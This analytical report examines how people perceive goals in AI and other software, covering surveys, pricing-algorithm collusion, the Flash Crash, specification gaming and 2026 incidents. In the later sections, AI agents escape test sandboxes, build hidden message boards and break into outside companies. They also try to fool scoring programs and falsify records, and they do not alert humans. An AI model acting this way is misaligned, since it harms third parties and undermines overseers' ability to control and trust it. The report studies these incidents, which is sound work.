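People may find it easier to say what AI is like than to rate its mind. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans, "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" They collected nearly 12,000 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. Collection began about six months after ChatGPT's release, so the study has no pre-release baseline.

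The researchers scored each answer by using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". "He is a teacher" is more probable than "It is a teacher", so a comparison with a teacher counts as human-like. The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the period. People compared AI more often to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and less often to a computer or a search engine.

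The score measures how human AI seems, which is a poor guide to whether people think it has a goal. Comparing AI to a guided missile would probably count as not human-like, although a missile follows its target when the target turns. One participant compared AI to a librarian who can recite what is in every book, but this librarian, though human, only answers questions.

The metaphors also became 41% warmer on the researchers' measure. An assistant has goals, but they are mostly her employer's. Someone who thinks of AI as a friendly assistant may therefore see purpose in it without suspecting that it has an objective in conflict with their own.

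### Goals, intelligence and feeling

The most widely reported figure comes from a 2024 study in which the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming gave 300 people in the US a short description of ChatGPT and then asked them about its mind. According to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, 67% thought ChatGPT might be self-aware or have conscious experiences. In the University of Waterloo's summary, Colombatto says that AI consciousness is "already a reality" for most of the public.

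Another survey suggests that conclusion is too strong. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers how likely it was that AI systems already had subjective experience (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). The median answer was 5% among the public and 1% among the researchers. The two surveys are compatible, because someone who sees a 5% chance that AI is conscious still attributes some possibility of consciousness to it. The public's mean answer was about 16%, so a minority must have given much higher figures.

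Neither result shows whether people see goals in AI. A thermostat keeps a room at a chosen temperature, but hardly anyone thinks it is clever or feels the cold. A newborn baby feels pain but can't make a plan. The table sorts the surveys by what respondents judged.

| Source | What respondents judged | Closest to |
|---|---|---|
| Pauketat and colleagues | whether existing AI can think analytically | intelligence |
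| Cheng and colleagues | the best metaphor for how AI works | none of the three |
| Colombatto and Fleming | whether ChatGPT can be conscious | feeling |
| Dreksler and colleagues | whether AI has experiences such as seeing or feeling pain | feeling |
| *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* | how far an entity can "make plans and work towards goals" | goals |

Colombatto and Fleming also asked about planning, reasoning and emotions. A later paper, *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), treats planning as part of intelligence and reports that people attribute intelligence separately from experience. Even planning is an imperfect measure of goal pursuit, because a chatbot can write a good wedding plan without trying to make the wedding happen.

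The public may also connect these qualities more closely than researchers do. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, most members of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge at a human level, but most researchers did not. People who think difficult work requires feeling and are sure that software feels nothing may underestimate what software can do.

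### Why conversation is a strong cue

In a conversation, the other party takes turns with the user, and its replies depend on what she has just said. She can change her question and see the answer change within seconds, whereas a recommender may take days to respond to what she does.

Even infants respond to turn-taking. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* (Reinecke, Ting and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which infants of 12 to 13 months watched an adult talk to a box covered in brown fur. The box answered in beeps that varied in pitch or length, roughly as speech does. When the box later turned to one side, the infants looked the same way, as they do with people but not with ordinary objects. Reinecke and colleagues add that infants rely on conversation more than on a familiar shape or self-started movement. If so, a chatbot's lack of a body should do little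 to stop people from seeing it as an agent.

First-person language adds to the effect. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, a review that compares animals with AI, reports that phrases such as "I might be wrong", an emotional tone and references to a personal past make people see more experience in a chatbot. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes survey evidence that self-reflection and emotional expression raise perceived consciousness more than apparent knowledge does. But the same cue made some respondents see less consciousness, perhaps because they took it for a trick. In the blog post *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist*, Reinecke argues that developers influence how human a chatbot seems when they decide whether it uses "I".

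Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 that his simple chatbot, ELIZA, showed "how easy it is to create and maintain the illusion of understanding".

*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* describes a study by Jacobs and colleagues in which people rated ChatGPT higher for both agency and experience after seeing three short prompts and its replies. This is better evidence than a correlation, but any impressive output might have had the same effect. To isolate the effect of conversation, the researchers would also have had to show people impressive output of another kind, such as three well-chosen playlists.

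A systematic review cited in *The Embodied Hijack* found that users attribute beliefs, intentions and goals even to systems they say have none. They do so most consistently when the system produces language and responds to what they do. Someone who denies in a questionnaire that ChatGPT wants anything may therefore still treat it as if it did.

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* points out that a user can predict ChatGPT's replies by thinking of it as a helpful assistant with suitable beliefs and goals. But the goal the user sees is the assistant's apparent goal of helping. Suppose a company trained a chatbot to make conversations last longer. A user could be certain that the chatbot was an agent, describe it as eager to help, and still miss the objective that explained why it kept asking her questions.

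### Do frequent users see more mind?

Colombatto and Fleming found that the more people used ChatGPT, the more consciousness they attributed to it. Using it may have persuaded them that it was conscious, or people who already saw a mind in it may have enjoyed using it more.

In the 2024 AIMS wave, Pauketat and colleagues surveyed a representative sample and another 1,510 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. In the Prolific sample, 64% had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% in the representative one. Yet the Prolific participants saw less mind in AI, with an average score of 40.6 against 45.6.

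The samples also differed in education, politics and religion, so the lower score doesn't show that talking to chatbots makes people more sceptical. Pauketat and colleagues' analysis suggests that exposure to stories and news about AI would, on its own, have raised the Prolific score. Most of the gap came from unmeasured factors.

The gap is also a reason for caution about two of the other studies, because Cheng and colleagues recruited through Prolific, as did *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*. Their samples matched the US population on characteristics such as age and ethnicity, but the Prolific sample in the AIMS comparison roughly did too.

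### Chatbots compared with other software

The most direct test of whether people overlook goal-directed systems with no face, body or visible motion would be to ask the same respondents about a chatbot and about a recommender, a fraud filter or a trading program. None of these surveys did so. The AIMS survey covers 11 kinds of AI and *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* covers 14 AI systems, but neither includes a program like the last three.

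*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* comes closest to testing this report's question, because some of the AI systems it covers neither converse nor have a body. Its 975 participants each rated a random half of 26 entities. AlphaZero scored slightly higher for agency than ChatGPT and two other chatbots, which suggests that conversation isn't what makes software seem purposeful. Cicero, which both negotiates and plays to win, scored highest of the AI systems, at 39 out of 100.

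The descriptions that participants read may explain much of this. They read that AlphaZero can "develop and employ advanced gaming strategies", that Cicero can use "deceptive strategies to compete", and that ChatGPT can answer questions and provide information. The researchers had in effect told participants which systems pursue a goal, and the goal of a game is obvious. A person watching recommended videos gets no such description of the system that recommends them.

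The agency score also averaged answers to two questions, one about working towards goals and one about self-control. A recommender might score high on the first and low on the second, since few people would say it restrains itself. The answers tended to correlate, but the average could still hide a difference between them for a particular system.

All 14 AI systems scored far below a corporation. A corporation has no face or body, so people evidently don't need either to judge that something makes plans. But they know a corporation consists of people who make plans, which may be why they readily see it as making plans too. The result also fits the view that users attribute a feed's purpose to the company behind it.

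Navigation software is another possible comparison. *Rethinking personhood and agency* (2026) mentions that people thank navigation systems for getting them to their destination safely. These systems find a new route when a driver misses a turn, which is good evidence of a goal. But they also speak to drivers, who may be thanking the voice.

Wording would strongly affect the results of any survey that did include a recommender. "Software that suggests videos" leaves out the objective, while "software that chooses videos to keep you watching" states it. Researchers could give each description to half of the respondents. If ratings of goal pursuit were much higher with the second description, people would be overlooking a goal that they readily accept once told about it. If ratings hardly changed, respondents either already knew about the objective or did not think it belonged to the software.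 A matching pair of descriptions for a chatbot would show whether people need less explanation to recognize its goals.

### What people learn from chatbots

Experience with chatbots might make people more likely to see goals in other software. On Andersen's account, people see agents where they expect them, and a year of talking to ChatGPT could make them more likely to expect agents in anything that runs on a computer. In a later study described by Reinecke and colleagues, Andersen and colleagues told participants that they had either a 5% or a 95% chance of meeting another being in a virtual forest. The forest contained no other beings, but participants who expected one reported more of them, and expectation mattered more than whether mist obscured the view.

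Any such effect would produce false alarms as well as hits. It would also require users to put their video feeds in the same category as ChatGPT, whereas participants in the forest knew exactly what to look for and where.

The opposite prediction is that the chatbot becomes the standard example of AI, and people stop thinking of anything else as AI. The move in metaphors from "computer" and "search engine" to "friend" and "teacher" fits this prediction. None of the 20 most common groups of metaphors describes a salesman or a newspaper editor, though either would suit a recommender quite well. Cheng and colleagues' questions had a similar slant. To measure how much AI people used, they listed tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney, all of which generate text or images.

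The metaphors are still weak evidence that chatbots make people overlook other software. People may never have thought of a feed as AI, and Cheng and colleagues have no answers from before ChatGPT to check this against. A person can also stop calling her feed "AI" and still know that it is trying to keep her watching.

In the representative AIMS sample of late 2024, 48% reported no experience with robots or AI, although 70% owned a smart device. Some of them may have meant only that they had none of the experiences listed in the survey, such as talking with an AI or reading a book about AI ethics. Others probably rely on a spam filter and scroll through recommended videos every day. When these people answer a survey question about whether AI has goals, they may not be thinking of the software they use most.

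## Market records: trading and pricing programs

A driver buying petrol can't tell from the posted price whether a person or a program set it, or what the program took into account. Researchers know more about pricing programs than about video feeds because the objective is seldom in doubt (the owner wants profit) and there is often a public record of prices. This lets them study whether such programs reach outcomes that customers and regulators fail to notice.

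### Two programs learn to charge more

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two firms that sell similar products, each using a program to set its price. Each unit costs 1 to make. If each firm charges whatever is most profitable given the other's current price, both end up at about 1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.925.

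Under the demand formula in the simulation, each firm earns about 0.22 per period at the competitive price and 0.34 at the monopoly price. But if one firm cuts its price to 1.65 while the other stays at 1.925, the first earns 0.41 and the other 0.19. Each firm therefore has a reason to undercut the other, which normally keeps prices down.

The programs start with no knowledge of the market and repeat these steps:

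1. Each program picks one of 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price.
2. It receives its profit and sees both prices. With 15 possible prices each, there are 225 possible situations.
3. It updates one number in a table. The table holds an estimate, Q, of the long-run profit from each price in each situation, or 3,375 numbers in all.
4. It usually picks the price with the highest Q for the new situation, but sometimes picks at random. Random choices become rarer over time.

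The update in step 3 is

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the new situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives to later profits. If α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, a program with an old estimate of 5, a profit of 0.3 and a best next estimate of 5.2 changes its estimate to about 5.04.

The pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues studied could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate. On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit, their profits ended up between 70% and 90%, depending on how fast the programs learned and how much they experimented. In the setting the researchers studied most closely, the average was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

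To find out why neither program undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one to lower its price for one period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program responded by dropping its price to about 1.54. Prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven periods. This price war made the cut unprofitable in more than 95% of sessions. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting, which is what economists mean by collusion.

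### Was it punishment?

A recent replication casts doubt on that conclusion. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and then switched off the learning. They also found high prices, and a price war after a forced price cut, but they ran further tests.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Force one program to cut its price | The other cut its price in 1,013 of 1,024 pairs |
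| Force one program to *raise* its price to the monopoly level | The other cut its price in 960 of 1,024 pairs |
| Pair each program with one that answers any undercutting with low prices forever | 77% undercut it within four periods |
| Calculate the most profitable way to depart from the learned prices | It would raise profit by 17.5% on average |
| Pair programs that had not trained together | Prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way from competitive to monopoly |

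A program that punishes undercutting has no obvious reason to respond the same way when its rival raises its price. In 914 pairs, all 225 situations eventually led back to the same prices, so these pairs would have returned to high prices after any disturbance. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that high prices last because neither program tries the price changes that would be profitable.

Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. After a small forced cut, both programs cut their prices further before raising them again, which the researchers thought would be odd if the system was only drifting back to rest. They also found that the extra profit fell from over 80% to 16% when programs gave much less weight to the future, as expected if the prospect of a price war kept prices high. But a fixed table of responses can also lower prices before raising them, without containing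 anything like a threat. Most pairs in the replication were trained under slightly different rules, but five pairs trained under the original rules gave similar results, with an average gain of 10.4% from the best departure.

Both sides accept that each program was built to raise its own profit, but they disagree about the strategy. Nobody set high prices for both firms as an objective. An economist who sees retaliation in the price war may therefore be seeing something that isn't there, as viewers did when they mistook randomly moving arrows for wolves.

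Whether the programs reliably bring about high prices depends on whether they are still learning. Calvano and colleagues also swapped the programs' partners but let the programs keep learning. Profits fell from 85% to about 20% on their scale and then rose again, and the programs settled in less than a tenth of the original training time. Programs that keep learning can recover at least partly from both an unusual price and an unfamiliar partner, while a pair that has stopped learning can recover only from the unusual price.

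Some programs reach high prices in a simpler way. The 2026 paper *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* reports high prices from software that has learned no threats. Calvano and colleagues describe how this can happen when a program estimates demand but ignores its competitors. If two shops both raise their prices by 10%, few customers switch, because the other shop has become more expensive too. Each program then estimates that price has little effect on demand and raises its price again.

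### Petrol stations in Germany

All these programs ran in simulated markets, and many needed a long time to learn. At medium settings, Calvano and colleagues' programs took about 850,000 periods to settle, which would be about eight years if each period lasted five minutes. However, prices began to rise much earlier, and firms can train programs before using them.

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations used it, so they looked for sudden changes in four things: how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, how it responded to oil prices, and how it responded to local weather. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, explain in an article of the same name that the team counted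 a station as a user if at least two of the four changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test.

Stations that buy software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. To reduce this problem, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted software to predict whether a given station would adopt it. They estimate that adoption raised margins, the gap between price and cost, by about 15%. Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and were then almost 40% higher than in areas where none did.

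If the software had only helped stations predict demand, it should also have helped stations without competitors, so the results suggest that it weakened competition. Stations in fully automated areas also became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices, but no more likely to respond to a price rise. This looks more like punishment than the behavior of the simulated programs, which responded to both cuts and rises, although competing shops also match each other's lower prices.

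The stations may also have had a common supplier. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. A supplier that collects data from several rivals could coordinate their prices even if no program learned to do so on its own. Clark and Ershov say that regulators should find out which stations use the same software, because the two explanations call for different remedies.

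Drivers would have had trouble noticing a 40% increase in a station's margin. If the margin were 8 cents a litre, the increase would add about 3 cents to a price that can change several times a day.

### Trading programs that stay cautious

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated speculators who know an asset's true value. If they all trade heavily, the price moves towards that value and they earn less. They would earn more as a group if each traded a little, but each has an incentive to trade more.

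Dou and colleagues gave each speculator a learning program like those in the pricing study. In markets with little random trading by others, the programs learned to trade cautiously until the price moved far from its usual level, then to trade heavily for a time. The researchers call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

In markets with a lot of random trading, the programs also made unusually high profits, but through what the paper calls "artificial stupidity". Heavy trading pays well on average, but a program can lose a lot when other people's random orders go against it. After such a loss, it may stop trading heavily and so never get the later results that would offset the bad luck. A lucky program keeps trading heavily until its results average out or a large loss makes it stop. Over time, most programs end up trading cautiously.

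In the second kind of market, someone who sees no plan to coordinate is right, but other investors still lose money because the programs trade less aggressively than they could.

Dou and colleagues call their work a proof of concept, and all their speculators used identical programs. At a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) said that a lack of data makes it hard to study the question in real markets. In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial writer Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be a secret agreement when Dou and colleagues say there was no agreement, communication or intent. His objection doesn't dispute the simulated profits, but it describes the difficulty for courts quite well.

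### A law about agreements

Competition authorities usually prove price-fixing with evidence that people communicated, such as emails or meetings. High prices alone prove little, because costs or demand may explain them. Calvano and colleagues write that the programs in their simulation "leave no trace whatever of concerted action". Clark and Ershov write that in most countries a firm does not break competition law by adopting pricing software on its own, even if prices rise.

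Recent American cases have mostly concerned software that several competitors share. Tenants filed more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice also sued, and in November 2025 it announced a proposed settlement that would stop RealPage from using competing landlords' recent private data to set rents. In August 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a case brought by Las Vegas hotel guests, holding that the hotels' licences for the same pricing software did not in themselves restrain trade. A California law in force since January 2026 bans using shared pricing algorithms to restrain trade, but the ban still applies only where there is an agreement or conspiracy.

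These cases and rules involve a supplier, a contract or a pool of data that courts can examine. If two firms bought different programs and shared nothing, courts would have only the prices and the code to examine.

Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a pricing program's code and test it in a simulated market, which they cannot do with a human manager. The replication shows how such a test could mislead an investigator who forced only a price cut. The investigator would see a price war and might report punishment, but forcing a price rise as well would cast doubt on that finding. A ban on programs that punish undercutting would also not prevent high prices that arise without punishment.

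In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay would let courts treat a program's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes while keeping people and companies responsible for it. They argue that legal intent has never simply described what goes on in someone's mind. Courts infer it from conduct, and they attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. When a program makes a contract without human review, American law finds the necessary intent in the decision to use the program. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Gervais and Nay cite, describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions, and discuss holding the people behind them to a standard of reasonable behaviour.

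Applied to pricing, the first approach would establish that each firm intended to make a profit, which is lawful, but would not by itself prove that the firms had an agreement. Under the second, a court could ask whether a reasonable firm would have tested its program against a rival's before using it, and could answer without deciding what the program's goal was.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones share index fell hundreds of points in a few minutes and recovered most of that loss within about 20 minutes. A joint report by the two US market regulators, published that September, described how a fund company had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in share prices. The program was set to sell at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

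Under such a rule, the program sells 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 change hands, and 4,500 after a minute in which 50,000 do. High-speed trading programs were buying contracts and quickly reselling them to one another, which raised the volume without bringing in many lasting buyers. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The selling program therefore sold faster as real demand dried up. Each program followed its own rule, and the crash could happen without being any program's objective.

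In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of contributing to the crash by using a program to place large orders he meant to cancel, so that other traders would think many people wanted to sell. He pleaded guilty to fraud and placing deceptive orders, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. Newspapers called him the "flash crash trader".

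Sarao did intend to deceive, as prosecutors said, but it doesn't follow that he planned the crash or that his intention explains why prices fell so far. The regulators' 2010 account explained the fall without him. Even if his orders made the fall worse, he did not plan how other programs would respond to falling prices and rising volume.

Someone could easily make this mistake about the crash and overlook the pricing software at her local petrol station. According to Willard and Russell-Wilks's theory, people look for somebody who wanted an event to happen when it is sudden and costly, as the crash was. Petrol margins rose gradually, with no obvious starting date, so few drivers would have looked for a cause beyond the price of oil.

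## When software meets its target in an unintended way: bug or strategy?

A pricing program that raises its owner's profit does what the owner wanted, whatever customers think of it. Other programs score well on their stated objective in ways their designers did not want. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. The best-known case involves a boat in a computer game.

### The boat that never finished

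CoastRunners is a boat race in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe using reinforcement learning to train a program to play it. The game gave no points for progress around the course, but they assumed that a program with a high score would also finish the race.

The program found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the program scored on average 20% more than human players.

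Clark and Amodei call the reward "faulty" in their title and the boat's circling a "strategy" in their text. Someone who sees the circling as a bug blames the scoring rule and expects the boat to race once the designers correct it. If they see it as a strategy, they attribute it to training, which searches for whatever scores most, and expect that search to find another exploit after the correction.

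A better rule can achieve a lot. DeepMind (2020) explained that the points for targets had made going in circles the optimal policy, and that rewards for intermediate steps can have this effect unless they are "potential-based". Rewards of that type depend only on a measure of progress, Φ. Leaving out the discounting of later rewards, the formula is

reward for a move = Φ(new position) − Φ(old position)

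Suppose the boat's progress goes from 20 to 22, then to 24, then back to 20 as it completes a circle. Its rewards are 2, 2 and −4, which add up to 0. Every loop gives 0, so this change removes the benefit of circling anywhere, including in places the designers never thought of. It would not stop the boat from cutting across a corner they forgot to wall off.

### What to look for after a patch

A narrower patch may only replace one unintended behavior with another. The table gives invented scores for a three-minute race, and the program ends up with whichever behavior scores highest.

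| Behaviour | Original game | Lagoon targets stop reappearing | All targets stop reappearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling in the lagoon | 1,200 | 30 | 30 |
| Circling near the starting line | 1,100 | 1,100 | 20 |
| Finishing the course | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the designers change only the targets in the lagoon, the program circles near the starting line instead, but it races if they change all the targets. A patch therefore ends the gaming when no other behaviour the program can find scores more than the one the designers want. A program that searches poorly might never find the loop near the starting line, so if it races as intended after a patch, that is weak evidence that a more capable program would too.

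A single recurrence doesn't settle whether the behaviour is a bug or a strategy, because the rule may have had two faults. Researchers should also check how common the second exploit was before the patch. Suppose the program circled near the starting line in 2% of races. If the two faults were unrelated, the figure should stay near 2% after the patch. If it rises to 90%, the search has moved to the next-best exploit, which is another case of equifinality, with the patch as the obstacle instead of the wall.

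The strategy reading also suggests limiting the search instead of closing exploits one at a time. In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) proposes rewarding a system for its score while keeping it close to a reference behaviour, which for the boat could be the way people race. He reports that this worked better than existing methods in realistic simulations. Where it works, the system exploits the scoring rule little even if the rule is still imperfect, which is hard to explain if the rule alone causes the exploits.

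### OpenAI's repairs in July 2026

Companies now run language models as agents, which carry out long tasks by operating other software. Many work in the background, with nobody watching each step. They have no face or body, and unless someone reads their logs, staff may notice only a busy server.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing such agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, on computers it had meant to isolate from the internet and from each other. The agents bypassed the isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The timeline below comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

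| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to agents in an ExploitGym test, but they decide that they need not stop it |
| 4 July | The agents' activity overloads a service that they share, and it fails |
| 5–6 July | Staff take the service offline, close the weaknesses they know of and switch to a clean copy, which wipes the message board |
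| 7 July | Testing resumes |
| 8 July | Agents have a new message board and reach the internet through a different weakness |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity and connects it to the break-in |

The staff who responded in July saw mainly a failed service and a security hole. OpenAI writes that the leaders in charge of the response did not recognize the importance of the messages between agents. The staff repaired the service, as they would after a bug, and within about a day of the restart the agents had found another way to do the same things. However, the staff who dealt with the June alert knew that agents were behind the activity. Their mistake may have been to underestimate what the agents would do next, but OpenAI has not published enough about their reasoning to show whether they thought the agents were pursuing a goal.

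As a patch test, the episode supports the strategy reading, with some reservations. OpenAI trained the main model during the weeks the earlier message board existed, so its agents may have been repeating a habit that training had rewarded. But a habit of using one channel would have failed once that channel was gone, whereas these agents built another.

The number of agents also matters, because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them. If each of 20,000 agents had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a new way out, there would be about an 86% chance (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰) that at least one would find it, and that agent could then tell the others. The recurrence is therefore good evidence about a large group of agents that can communicate, but weaker evidence about a typical agent working alone.

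### Pressure from impossible tasks

The strategy reading also implies that agents should look for exploits mostly when honest work fails. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one: (0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700).

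According to the technical report, cheating became more common during the training that led to the main model. In one example from OpenAI, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original and was rewarded. OpenAI has patched the "vast majority" of the reward hacks it has seen but concedes that some still get through, particularly as tasks become more complex and models more capable. It has not published how often agents find a new exploit after one is patched, which would be the best evidence of whether the cheating is a bug or a strategy.

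Another break-in isn't inevitable. After the first, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task. The attack rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. This supports changing the conditions in which agents work as well as fixing each vulnerability. However, OpenAI designed the test itself and calls related experiments preliminary.

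Two counts from elsewhere show that the July case was not the only one, though neither involved testing patches. The Decoder reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. That count has no denominator, so it can't be turned into a rate. In a review of its own tests, Anthropic checked 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six affected runs, or about one in 23,500, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. This figure leaves out ordinary cheating because Anthropic was looking for a serious kind of incident.

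### One break-in, several descriptions

OpenAI (2026) first described the break-in on 21 July, writing that its models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". In August it called the agents' actions "unintended" and "a byproduct" of their attempts to solve the tests. It also called the actions reward hacking, cited the boat race as an early example, and called the incident a "warning shot".

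Journalists' descriptions varied more. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". Two days later, it referred to OpenAI's "rogue models", and in August it called the affair a "rogue AI incident". Willison (2026) called the attack "accidental" in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on the company, reporting that it had "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

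The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on the message board, and about 700 of them joined a coordinated attack on Hugging Face. The transcripts include each agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and the investigators saw none conclude that it was an intended part of the test. One agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part.

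These records contradict the claim that the AI did not know it was hacking. The attack was accidental in the sense that OpenAI didn't intend it, but the agents' reasoning shows that many of them took part deliberately.

### What the agents were after

METR found that stealing the answers did not seem to be the main purpose when agents broke into a company's systems during a test. OpenAI's first account gave the impression that it was, and most people would probably guess the same.

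The investigators used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. One agent could have several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the program that scored the test, or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
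| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset the software they had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The primary motive was understanding the scoring program for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%. METR warns that these motives were hard to tell apart, since an agent might want records of earlier attempts to see how the scoring worked. The investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents involved, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

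The order of events provides better evidence, because it doesn't depend on anyone's classification. Within hours of setting up the message board, and more than two days before the break-in, agents on it had worked out how to produce correct answers. If they had only wanted answers, they could have stopped there. They carried on because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would reject an answer obtained by cheating. They wanted to find out how the program worked so that they could fool it.

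The agents were mistaken, because OpenAI's version did not check how an agent got its answer, so the answers they already had would have passed. An observer who assumed that the agents were pursuing the actual score could not explain why they kept going. The maze-solving model described earlier presents a similar problem, since many of its wrong moves were correct according to its own inaccurate map.

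"Reward hacking" doesn't fully describe their behaviour either. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments that could help only the other agents. One wrote that sacrificing its run would be "rational" because its chances were already poor. OpenAI suggests that the agents learned to cooperate in training that rewarded teamwork, then cooperated where nobody had asked them to. That would make the cooperation a side effect of an earlier objective.

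### What "misconfiguration" covers

Anthropic's cases show how fault language can spread from one part of an event to another. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it attributed the internet access to "a misconfiguration inside a third-party evaluation environment".

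In that sentence, the word explains how the models got online. Valverde (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, reports the company's position that the cause was a misunderstanding with a testing partner and that the models had not deliberately tried to escape. The incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, went further. Its AI-written entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), calls the event a "malfunction (due to misconfiguration of test environments)" that directly caused the unauthorised access. The misconfiguration now seemed to explain the break-ins as well as the open connection.

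Another incident makes that explanation doubtful. In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had given it internet access on purpose, so correcting a setting would not have been enough. As in the other three incidents, the model was running without its usual safeguards against hacking, which was also a deliberate choice.

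Official categories can hide a goal in a similar way. The AI Incident Database lists the boat race as "Unintentional", which under its definitions means an unexpected outcome "from pursuing a goal". But a reader who sees only the label will probably think of an accident.

### What "rogue" leaves out

METR found little evidence that "rogue" agents had turned against their owners. Agents frequently reasoned about getting past automated checks, and some tried to falsify the records of what they had done, but they did this to fool the scoring program. There were only rare and weak signs that they wanted to deceive people. But the agents also showed little loyalty to their owners. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

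The word also draws attention away from OpenAI's decisions. The company switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do, gave some agents enough computing time to run for days, and included tasks that may have had no solution. It did not run its usual monitoring of agents' reasoning on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company had reasons for these choices, since a test with every safeguard on would not show how dangerous a model could be if someone removed them. But readers need to know about the choices to judge whether the same thing could happen elsewhere.

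METR's account also has a gap, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the quality of the safeguards and of the company's response. Someone who read only that account would learn a lot about the agents but little about the people running them. The Axios article comes closer to covering both, since it blames OpenAI for missing the signs and also describes the models as exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments.

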